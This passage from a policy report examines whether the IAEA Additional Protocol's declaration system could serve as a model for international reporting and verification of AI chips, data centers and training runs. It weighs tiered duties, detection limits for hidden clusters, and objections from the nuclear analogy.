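Commerce expected no more than 15 companies to exceed these thresholds. A cluster would need about 101,000 H100s to reach 10²⁰ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, or about half that many in 8-bit arithmetic. Ruritania's imaginary campus, with 40,000 H100s in use, is below both figures, so its owner would not have had to report the hardware. But if a developer used all those chips for a single training run at 40 percent of their rated speed, the run would pass 10²⁶ operations after about 73 days, and the developer would have had to report it.

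The proposal therefore covered far fewer clusters than the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which sets a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. But it would have given much earlier notice than the Protocol does. A company planning a large training run in the next six months would have had to tell Commerce before it started. Under the Protocol, Lakeside can make tubes for ten months before its first report is due.

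President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and Commerce never finalized the proposal. The AI reporting duty lasted less than 15 months. The nuclear act took much longer to pass, but it has stayed in force through four changes of president.

No federal rule known to be in force in late 2026 requires AI developers in general to report large training runs or clusters. The Commerce Department learns about some chips from export licence applications, and California collects summaries of some risk assessments. Neither source would give the US government a national inventory, let alone one it could send abroad.

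### What an AI statute would need

| | What the nuclear act provides | What the 2023 order relied on | What an AI statute could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Company reports and IAEA visits | The Defense Production Act's power to gather industrial information | Explicit power to send reports to an international agency and admit its inspectors |
| Confidentiality | Exemption from freedom-of-information requests | The 1950 act's protection for confidential business information | One marking and one set of handling rules for every recipient |
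| Penalties | Up to $25,000 per violation; up to five years in prison | Up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both | Fines that rise with a company's revenue |
| Reporting agency | Commerce compiles reports from several agencies | Commerce | Enough technical staff to check the figures |

Legal authority is the hardest part to improvise. A president can order a survey under the Defense Production Act, but that law was written for the government's own use of the information. Without a new statute, an AI company could challenge the government's right to share its answers with foreign officials or to bring those officials into its data center. The new statute could copy the nuclear act's warrant procedure almost unchanged, since that procedure depends on evidence about a report and not on anything specific to uranium.

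The nuclear act's fines would be too small to deter large AI developers. A developer with yearly revenue of $500 million, the level at which California's heaviest duties begin, takes in $25,000 about every 26 minutes. The threat of prison might still deter its executives, but prosecutors would have to prove that the executives acted wilfully. A fine based on revenue, as in the EU, would be a more practical penalty for a late or careless report.

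Commerce is the obvious agency to collect the reports because it already handles the nuclear forms and the export licences for chips. Congress should let it adjust the technical thresholds by regulation. Otherwise a change in chip design could require a new act, and the last act took Congress three years.

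## What nuclear-weapon states agreed to declare, and duties for leading AI states

Nothing obliged the US, Russia, the UK, France or China to make a declaration, so each chose which parts of the Protocol to accept, and the US could leave out defence work. Their choices made sense in a system meant to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would have a different problem, because most of the world's AI chips are in the US and China.

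### Why the five could have stayed out

Article III of the NPT requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. A 2016 report by the French Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, points out that a weapon state by definition does not have to show that it has no military programme. If inspectors found undeclared plutonium in France, they would only confirm that France makes nuclear weapons.

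All five nuclear-weapon states had signed safeguards agreements, called voluntary offers, before the Protocol existed. France lists the facilities it is willing to open, and the IAEA chooses from that list. In 2014 the list had 17 facilities, of which the IAEA selected three and inspected two. According to the Assemblée nationale, the weapon states made these offers for a political reason, since they could hardly ask others to accept safeguards while accepting none themselves.

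### What the other states wanted

The non-weapon states complained mainly about competition. According to *Guidelines for the preparation and submission of declarations pursuant to article 2* (2025), published by the British nuclear regulator, ONR, some of these states said their nuclear industries carried a "burden" that rival industries in the weapon states did not necessarily share. Spain argued on more practical grounds that although only a state that had promised to declare everything could have a clandestine programme, finding one would take the active cooperation of other countries.

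The five nuclear-weapon states resisted at first. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, in October 1996 they sided with India, which wanted the Protocol's title to restrict it to states with comprehensive safeguards agreements. Russia objected that monitoring the vast number of nuclear facilities in weapon states would cost too much.

By January 1997 most of the five nuclear-weapon states had decided to accept some of the measures. The committee's chairman then explained how the two groups could commit themselves with "a certain degree of parallelism". The weapon states would tell the Board what they would accept before it voted. Japan and Germany said they attached great importance to this. On 15 May each of the five made its statement, and the Board approved the Protocol at the same meeting.

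Under the foreword to INFCIRC/540, a nuclear-weapon state accepts the measures it "has identified as capable of contributing" to the Protocol's non-proliferation and efficiency aims. The measures must also be consistent with Article I of the NPT, which bars nuclear-weapon states from helping others acquire nuclear weapons. The UK proposed this wording after consulting the other four nuclear-weapon states, and the US said it was the most that all five could agree on.

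Australia wanted each nuclear-weapon state to consult the IAEA before choosing what to report, but the chairman dropped the idea after China and Russia objected. Brazil had already complained about letting states choose, and its complaint was reasonable because each of the five alone decides which of its own reports would be useful.

### What each of them accepted

The British terms below come from the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the United Kingdom* (2018), and most of the French terms come from a 2013 French Senate report. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021) summarises the Russian and Chinese protocols.

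| State and year in force | Categories accepted | Main limits | Visits under the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2009 | All | Excludes activities of direct national security significance | Yes |
| UK, 2004 (new version at the end of 2020) | Research, manufacturing, mines, early-stage and exempt material, waste, exports, ten-year plans | Nearly all only where a non-weapon state is involved; no descriptions of sites | Yes; elsewhere in the country, samples first |
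| France, 2004 | Similar to the UK | Only where a non-weapon state is involved; no descriptions of sites | Yes; elsewhere in the country, samples only |
| Russia, 2007 | Nuclear trade and fuel-cycle cooperation | Only with non-weapon states | None |
| China, 2002 | Nuclear trade and fuel-cycle cooperation | Only with non-weapon states | None |

A few added words in the UK's protocol narrow what it must declare. The UK declares fuel-cycle research only if the research is for a non-weapon state, in cooperation with one, or "otherwise relevant to" one. A factory that makes flasks for spent fuel must be declared only if its work is linked to a non-weapon state's fuel cycle. The ten-year plan is an exception, because it covers the UK's whole civil fuel cycle.

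The UK also weakened the model text's standard for managed access. Inspectors need only be able to resolve a question or inconsistency about the declaration, rather than give credible assurance that nothing undeclared is going on. But the UK adopted the principle that inspectors may visit any location it provides information about.

France removed every reference to sites and decommissioned facilities. Article 2 of its protocol, quoted in another Sénat document, divides the job of submitting the declaration between France and Euratom, the European nuclear body, which already collects data on uranium mines and trade. Visits to France are meant to provide clues about other countries' secret work, not France's own. In early 2016, nearly twelve years after the protocol took effect, the French foreign ministry told parliament that no such visit had taken place.

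Russia and China allow no visits under their protocols, although the IAEA may inspect certain facilities under their older voluntary offers. China's protocol was the first of the five to take effect. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Safeguards* (2010) presents this as evidence of China's support for safeguards. The US accepted the most obligations of the five states, and its protocol was the last to take effect.

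### Reporting on one's customers

Suppose a British company sells a machine for chopping spent fuel to Smalitania, one of the IAEA's fictional states, which has declared no work on reprocessing. The UK reports the export, and the IAEA asks Smalitania what the machine is for. The UK would not have had to report a sale of the same machine to France or to a plant in England.

These reports help reveal hidden programmes in other countries without limiting the state that sends them. The UK can reprocess as much fuel as it likes, and its export reports do not show how much plutonium it has.

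The French implementing act, reproduced in IRSN's *Loi 2016 113* (2016), defines a non-weapon state as any state other than the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, and ONR uses the same definition. India and Pakistan therefore count as non-weapon states, although both have nuclear weapons, and sales to them are reportable. But if Russia sold centrifuges to China, neither country would have to tell the IAEA under its protocol.

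### Why the exemption would not work for AI

Epoch AI estimates that the US and China have about 82 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. If they declared only their dealings with other countries, the agreement would leave out most of the computing done on that capacity, and a limit on large training runs would apply mainly to countries with little chance of reaching it.

The weapon states' approach could still suit a narrower agreement. If the US and China only wanted to keep advanced AI from spreading, for example to armed groups or hostile governments, they could report their chip exports and foreign cloud customers and say nothing about their own laboratories. Other governments might reasonably ask why they should help the two countries protect their lead.

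It would also be hard to say who belonged in the exempt group. The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. AI has no comparable event, and a country can gain a lot of computing power in two or three years.

The three designs below are illustrations based on the nuclear experience and do not come from a published proposal.

### Equal duties for every state

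The best argument for equal duties is that companies could not escape them by building their next campus in another country. If every country used the same form and thresholds, analysts could also compare any exporter's report with any importer's. German and Japanese officials would not have to explain to their companies why American competitors had less paperwork.

Euratom shows that a nuclear-weapon state can accept inspections of its civil nuclear material. It applies the same rules to this material in France as in Germany, and excludes material for defence. In 2014 it carried out 304 inspections in France, which took 1,416 person-days, nearly 39 percent of its total inspection effort, according to the Assemblée nationale. However, France accepted these inspections from a community of close partners that it had helped to found, and the US and China share no such institution.

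The same rules can require less paperwork from states with little to declare. About a hundred states with very little nuclear material have a "small quantities protocol", which suspends most of the detailed safeguards procedures. Since 2005, the standard version has allowed inspections and required an initial report on nuclear material, as well as notice as soon as the state decides to build a nuclear facility. A country with few AI chips could similarly submit a single page each year and give notice of its first large data center.

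The larger difficulty is that the same rules would burden some states much more than others. If an inspecting agency made 100 visits a year and distributed them in proportion to Epoch AI's estimates of computing capacity, 72 would be in the US and 10 in China. The US Senate might consider that unequal treatment.

### Heavier duties above a threshold

A system of tiers would accept this imbalance openly. Every state would declare something, but those with the most computing power would declare more and do so more often. The tiers might look like this:

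| AI computing in the country | Duties |
|---|---|
| Below 10,000 H100-equivalents | A yearly total, and notice of any large new data center |
| 10,000 to 1 million | A chip inventory, imports and exports, and descriptions of campuses |
| Above 1 million | All of these every quarter, plus research, project plans and regular visits |

Tiers are attractive because they depend on a state's capabilities rather than its status. A state that became more capable would move up a tier without a new negotiation, and the treaty would not have to name any state as a leading power. Most governments would have few duties, which should make it easier for them to join.

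The threshold would be contentious. Applying Epoch AI's country shares to its January 2026 estimate of 15 million H100-equivalents gives the US about 11 million and China about 1.5 million. China could declare 900,000 and drop out of the top tier, and outside estimates are probably too rough to disprove that figure. The top threshold should therefore be far below China's likely total, perhaps at 200,000, even though this could put several other countries in that tier.

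The threshold would also have to rise over time. A country with 100,000 H100-equivalents whose stock doubled every nine months, as world sales have been doing, would pass 1 million in two and a half years. A threshold of, say, 2 percent of the world total would adjust automatically, but no state could be sure of its own tier until the others had submitted honest figures.

If American companies built enough data centers in Malaysia, Malaysia could end up in the top tier because of chips it does not control. It would be reasonable to count such chips towards both countries' totals when assigning tiers. The inventory would still list them only once, in Malaysia, where inspectors could find them.

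### Voluntary offers by the leaders

A great advantage of voluntary offers is that all five weapon states made them. An offer can also suit a country's laws and its mix of civil and military work. France made this argument in 1997, noting that some weapon states kept the two separate while in others they overlapped. An offer becomes legally binding once it becomes a protocol.

The US and China could start quickly by each offering to list its largest clusters. They could agree to publish their offers on the same day, so that neither had to go first. Publishing before other states voted on the full agreement would let those states see what the US and China had offered to declare.

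The US and China might each declare only what the other already knows. The US could list data center campuses that anyone can see in satellite images. China could copy its nuclear protocol and report only its trade with third countries. India's nuclear protocol is an example of how little a state can offer. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, it requires India to share information only about exports.

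An AI agreement would therefore need to set a minimum that each leading AI state must offer, including the total number of accelerators in the country and some way to check that number. Australia's rejected proposal would also help, because it would let an inspecting agency say which missing item it most needed. Such a provision might be difficult to obtain, since China and Russia refused even to be obliged to consult the IAEA.

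Tiers seem the best of the three designs for a permanent agreement because they put the heaviest duties where most of the computing is, though voluntary offers are a more realistic way to begin.

### What the US and China would gain and reveal

The US would probably learn more from a Chinese chip inventory than China would from an American one. American companies publish financial accounts and announce their data centers, and outsiders track the construction. Estimates for China are less reliable. Epoch AI, for example, made a large revision to its estimate for Huawei's Wuhu data center.

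An honest inventory with serial numbers would also require China to admit to having any smuggled Nvidia chips, and American investigators could use the numbers to trace who had sold them. China would therefore have a strong reason to leave these chips out, which would make the inventory inaccurate from the start. The US could promise not to use the first declaration to enforce its export controls, or China could give the serial numbers only to an international agency. The IAEA Board set a precedent for leniency in its treatment of South Korea in 2004.

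China would mainly gain early warning of what American companies were about to train, but only if the US declared research, project plans and use as well as chips. The US would probably also want to keep a national security exclusion.

China could conceivably agree to be more open about how many chips it has if the US said more about its training plans. But each would be revealing the information it has most reason to protect, and the US might doubt that the Chinese count was complete.

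### The Paris Call

The most recent test of what governments will sign is not encouraging. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the US nor China signed.

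The Call does not require anyone to declare chips, data centers or research, so it would not have produced an inventory even if the two most important governments had signed it. Both stayed out even though it required much less than any of the three designs. They may have objected to this particular text or to a French initiative, so their absence does not prove that they would refuse an agreement with each other.

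The companies were more willing than the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not. Companies could publish some of the information a declaration would contain, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do for automated research, but they cannot commit their government to admitting foreign inspectors.

The weapon states also resisted at first, but most changed their position within about three months. They wanted Germany, Japan and others to accept the Protocol, and those countries could ask for something in return. Countries other than the US and China have less to bargain with in AI. Their best asset may be the supply chain, since a full account of the world's chips would need export reports from the Netherlands and production figures from Taiwan. They could offer these on condition that the US and China first say what they themselves will declare.

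## Objections to carrying the model over to AI

Several objections apply to the whole idea of a declaration rather than to any one entry, so an AI agreement could fail even with up-to-date equipment lists and a workable definition of research.

### No particles to sample

Work with uranium or plutonium sheds particles too small to see, and cleaning rarely removes them all. If a particle in an environmental sample contains 60 percent uranium-235, it did not come from a plant that enriches uranium only to 5 percent, whatever the plant's records show. This leads to the following objection:

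1. A declaration deters cheating only if inspectors have some chance of finding what a state left out.
2. In nuclear work, sampling gives them that chance even years later, as it did in South Korea.
3. A training run leaves no particles, so a hall that trained a forbidden model last year looks the same as one that hosted websites.
4. An AI declaration would therefore deter much less cheating.

The third premise is true, and no published method replaces sampling after the event. But AI work leaves other traces, mostly before and during a training run. Builders clear land, chips cross borders, computers draw power and give off heat, and employees know what they are working on.

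How much these traces help depends largely on the size of the data center. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) looked for the size below which each detection method stops working. They conclude that satellites reliably reveal data centers above about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly because the cooling equipment is visible. A data center of that size can fit into 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a small building with a row of them stands out.

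The next table combines their findings with different proposals' training limits. Scher and colleagues' draft would normally forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, while two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the limit at 10²⁷. The times in the table are based on Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed.

| Hidden cluster | Cooling equipment visible from above | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
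|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the cluster fits in a 12-meter container | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | A cooling plant too big for the building | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | A very large cooling plant | 3 hours | 4 months |

Satellites would therefore be a fairly good check on the higher limit and a poor one on the lower.

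The 10 MW figure is weakly supported. It rests on a single open study, whose software found every data center above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a state is trying to, outsiders cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

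Satellites also reveal little about what a building is for. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers. Thermal images have the same limitation. In *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, the satellite company SatVu says its thermal image makes clear which parts of the center are active. But an analyst who did not already know the site could not tell from the image whether the computers were mining cryptocurrency or training a model.

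Electricity records have a similar lower limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, a list short enough for inspectors to work through. But a cluster of 100 H100s uses about 100 kW, the same as many mid-size commercial customers, and there are millions of those customers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) also warns that energy monitoring may detect only large violations. Monitoring is more useful at a data center that inspectors already know about. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a power meter there can detect training hidden among declared work with finished models.

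In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI cautions that the many data centers below 100 MW, some too obscure to appear in any news report or database, could together contain a significant amount of AI computing.

Trade and company records can show that chips are missing without showing where they went. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work would leave about a million unaccounted for, which is a very loose upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster. Elliot Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At 2025 prices, that would buy roughly 100,000 H100s.

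People who work at a hidden data center may be the best source of information about it. Wasil and colleagues point to a US programme that gives people who report securities fraud 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. Three people received $83 million for exposing how Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. Baker and colleagues think such programmes are simple enough to start now, but that their effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. The programmes may therefore work less well for small clusters, since one with 100 chips needs very few people.

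None of these methods can replace sampling, but the manufacturing and export entries in a declaration could make up for part of its absence. If governments track every new AI chip from the factory onwards, inspectors only have to search for chips made before the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten find that most of the eight proposals they compare focus more on monitoring known data centers than on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones.

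### A measure that drifts

For decades, the IAEA has used 8 kg of plutonium as the approximate amount a state would need for a first bomb. A chip count has no such stable meaning, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips. If a state declared the same 10,000 H100s every year, it could still do more with them over time.

The fastest-changing figure is the cost of running a model. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did as well for $0.0004 per question.

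The cost of a given score fell by a factor of about 13 a year, but this doesn't mean that a declared stock of chips can do 13 times as much each year, because cost can fall without the chips doing more. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score was falling six times as fast as the cost of computing. If they were comparing exponential rates, computing became about 35 percent cheaper each year, which explains a factor of about 1.5. The remaining factor of eight or nine includes better methods and smaller models, which let the same chips do more, but also lower profit margins, which don't.

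Profit margins may matter quite a lot. The cost of achieving a given score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of the overall trend ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance.

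The threefold yearly fall in required operations that Scher and colleagues cite is the better guide for training. At that rate, and with the same training time, a model that takes 100,000 H100s to train today would take about 10,000 in two years and 1,000 in a little over four. By then the building housing the chips would probably be too small for satellites to identify, and newer chips would make it even smaller.

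Developers can also improve a model's answers without training it again. According to *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, reasoning models do better on many tasks when more money is spent on running them. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, therefore considers it defensible to monitor training computation for now, but not permanently. This objection applies more to reports on training runs than to a chip inventory, because running a model for longer also requires chips.

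Baker and colleagues largely accept the objection. They think an agreement to limit computation could at most delay states from reaching a given capability. Verification would cover the most advanced models, giving governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. States could gain more time by restricting chip production, but at a high cost.

How states should respond to the drift therefore depends on the agreement's purpose. If they want to prevent a particular capability, they have to keep lowering the threshold until the clusters are too small to find. If they want early notice of the most powerful models, they can raise the threshold as leading developers build larger clusters, which are also the easiest to detect. An expanded declaration suits early notice much better because it was designed to inform other states rather than impose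 limits.

### Models that anyone can copy

Hardware declarations would show who could train a powerful model, but a finished model is a file that a state can obtain without training anything. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn add in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that companies have commercial reasons to make their models widely available.

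People can also get similar models without stealing them. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are no more than a year behind the most advanced models on several measures. A government could study every declaration of a rival's data centers and still not know which models were running on computers outside them.

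The usual reply is that having a model is different from being able to run it at scale. One server with eight H200s can hold a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would not require anyone to declare that server. But a state that wanted to run a huge number of AI agents on 10,000 such servers would need 80,000 H200s. An inventory would list those chips, and if it left them out, the building that housed them would be hard to hide.

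This reply works for uses that require many chips, such as automating research or a large part of an economy, but not for harm that a small group could do with one capable model. Inspectors would learn almost nothing about that danger from hardware declarations, so governments would need other safeguards, such as tests before release and better security for model weights.

Copying also makes timing crucial. Daley points out that if inspectors detect a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning. A yearly report of completed training runs would have this defect, so developers would have to declare large runs in advance.

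### Declarations that expose secrets

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered the US three on-site inspections a year to check for secret underground nuclear tests, and the US asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish a test from an earthquake, and inspectors could help identify tests but could also use the visits to spy. The two governments did not agree on the number of inspections or settle their other differences, and the test-ban treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

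Daley expects AI to cause a worse version of the same dispute. The essay imagines an agreement in which the US and China must declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let a jointly governed body monitor it. The difficulty then feeds on itself:

1. Each government fears that monitoring will expose secrets, so it limits what it shares.
2. With less information, the other side cannot be sure that it is complying.
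3. Opponents of the agreement at home use this doubt to demand stricter proof.
4. Stricter proof requires more access, which makes the original fear worse.

Better technology does not necessarily protect confidential information, because software that can detect a forbidden training run can also extract information nobody agreed to reveal. For example, regular reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. A government also has to consider what future software could extract from the data it hands over now.

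Daley proposes two remedies. The first is "filterability", in which monitoring equipment would separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state could check what the monitors had collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited verification tasks, but Daley calls it conjecture that this would work against a hostile government. The second remedy is for both sides to jointly test claims about possible cheating, using agreed assumptions, so that opponents of a deal cannot invent a new technical doubt whenever one is close. Daley expects these measures to slow the cycle but not stop it.

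The first half of this cycle occurred on a small scale in METR's examination of Anthropic's research, where readers had to take more on trust after the company removed evidence.

The Protocol is a partial counterexample. In 1997 its members decided in advance how much proof would be enough. They ruled out systematic checks of the declaration and accepted "credible assurance" where they had to protect secrets. They have not kept raising the standard since, though partly because they could not agree on any changes.

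*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), an earlier study by the RAND paper's lead author, is also more optimistic. It notes that nearly all states agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities. It argues that governments could manage the secrecy problem for AI as well, if researchers first develop secure ways to inspect chips without exposing what is on them. That condition is essentially the filterability that Daley considers unproven.

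Daley's cycle would affect some parts of an expanded declaration more than others. A rival can already see most large buildings from space, and an exporter's report describes a sale that the buyer also knows about. States could therefore begin with buildings and trade, and only later monitor what chips compute.

Daley assumes that both governments would rather have warning of the other's progress than the chance to surprise it, and no monitoring design can ensure that they do. If the government that is ahead expects a small advantage to become permanent, it has little reason to sign an agreement.

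### A technology unlike nuclear energy

The broadest objection is that nuclear agreements are the wrong model for AI. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the nuclear system keeps its members because it is essentially an export cartel, which gives countries access to nuclear technology for energy and refuses it to those that want weapons. A cartel works only if its members control something others cannot get elsewhere, and Horowitz and Kahn see no such input in AI. Chips come closest, but smugglers already move them, and Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese companies to catch up eventually with the few firms that now dominate production.

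They also object that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, which supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy. They add that the value of AI rises gradually with its performance, while even one old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position. They would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely used technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

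Ian Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, accepts that safeguards provide confidence about declared nuclear material and facilities but doubts that the model suits AI. Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?* summarises the case against the model: private companies dominate AI, and AI is intangible, which makes it hard to safeguard in the way that inspectors safeguard uranium. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, consider AI and nuclear technology too different for the model to carry over.

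An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) adds that civil and military nuclear work are fairly easy to tell apart. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, so either activity is a warning sign. By contrast, a company could train a medical AI model and a model for cyberattacks on the same chips, so inspectors would have no equally clear sign to look for.

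Krawec replies that such critics reject the IAEA as an institution without examining its individual tools. Krawec attributes the agency's effectiveness to its comparison of three streams of information: what states report, what inspectors measure, and what analysts learn from everything else. This comparison does not depend on radioactivity. For instance, the IAEA's open-source system collects news, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day and labels each item by country and facility. Analysts then confirm or discard the items, often in less than an hour a day.

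This answer is good on tools but weak on leverage. Anyone can compare a company's announcements with satellite images, but only a government can order the company to report its chips. Krawec's own low rating for mandatory inventories reflects this. The cartel argument is mainly an objection to attempts to stop AI from spreading. The US and China could exchange declarations to avoid surprising each other even if every other country could buy all the chips it wanted.

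A more serious difficulty for a declaration is that the value of AI increases gradually. IAEA inspectors know roughly how much missing plutonium would matter, but there is no comparable amount for chips. The parties would have to choose a threshold and then defend it against the demands for stricter proof that Daley describes.

### Starting without decades of inspections

Like the Protocol, an AI agreement would bind only the states that accepted it, but unlike the Protocol, it would have no earlier inspection system to build on. Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. Early safeguards covered only research reactors, for example, and the US and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they inspected long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends starting AI verification with an incomplete system whose powers states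 can extend quickly when they want to.

The record of mature verification systems is encouraging, but few attempts to cheat are known, and successful ones may have gone undetected. According to Baker, the strongest widely used system for each of three purposes (preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, limiting US and Soviet arsenals, and detecting nuclear tests) had no known major failures up to 2023. These systems also took a long time to mature. Moving from the 1972 safeguards model to the Protocol took 25 years and the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program, and that would be a long time to wait for a verification system for AI.

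An AI agreement would also have to settle who inspects. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an international organisation 47 percent of the time, about ten times the rate for two-party treaties. These inspectors also relied on remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often.

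The study came out of a two-day research event, and the two-party treaties it names are all between the US and the Soviet Union or Russia, so the 95 percent figure may reflect those two governments more than pairs of states in general. The practical reason for the pattern is still convincing. Two states can inspect each other without much organisation, but a hundred states could not all inspect one another the way the US and the Soviet Union did. For 13 years, 30 Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

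An AI agreement might need both bilateral inspections and multilateral declarations. The US and China could inspect each other's largest data centers, while an international body collected and compared everyone's declarations. Andersson Sundén and colleagues favor a new international body that would rely mainly on continuous monitoring. They would also let unusual findings trigger an inspection automatically, because states are often reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful ally.

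Clauses against interference and concealment would be especially useful in an AI agreement. The database contains ten that forbid interfering with the other side's satellites and similar means of monitoring, and seven that forbid concealment, all in two-party treaties. Under a similar clause for AI, disguising a large data center would itself be a violation, and inspectors would not have to prove what the chips inside had computed.

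Recruiting the inspectors may be harder than drafting the clause, because anyone who understood a leading AI laboratory well enough to catch it cheating would probably be offered a job at one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.
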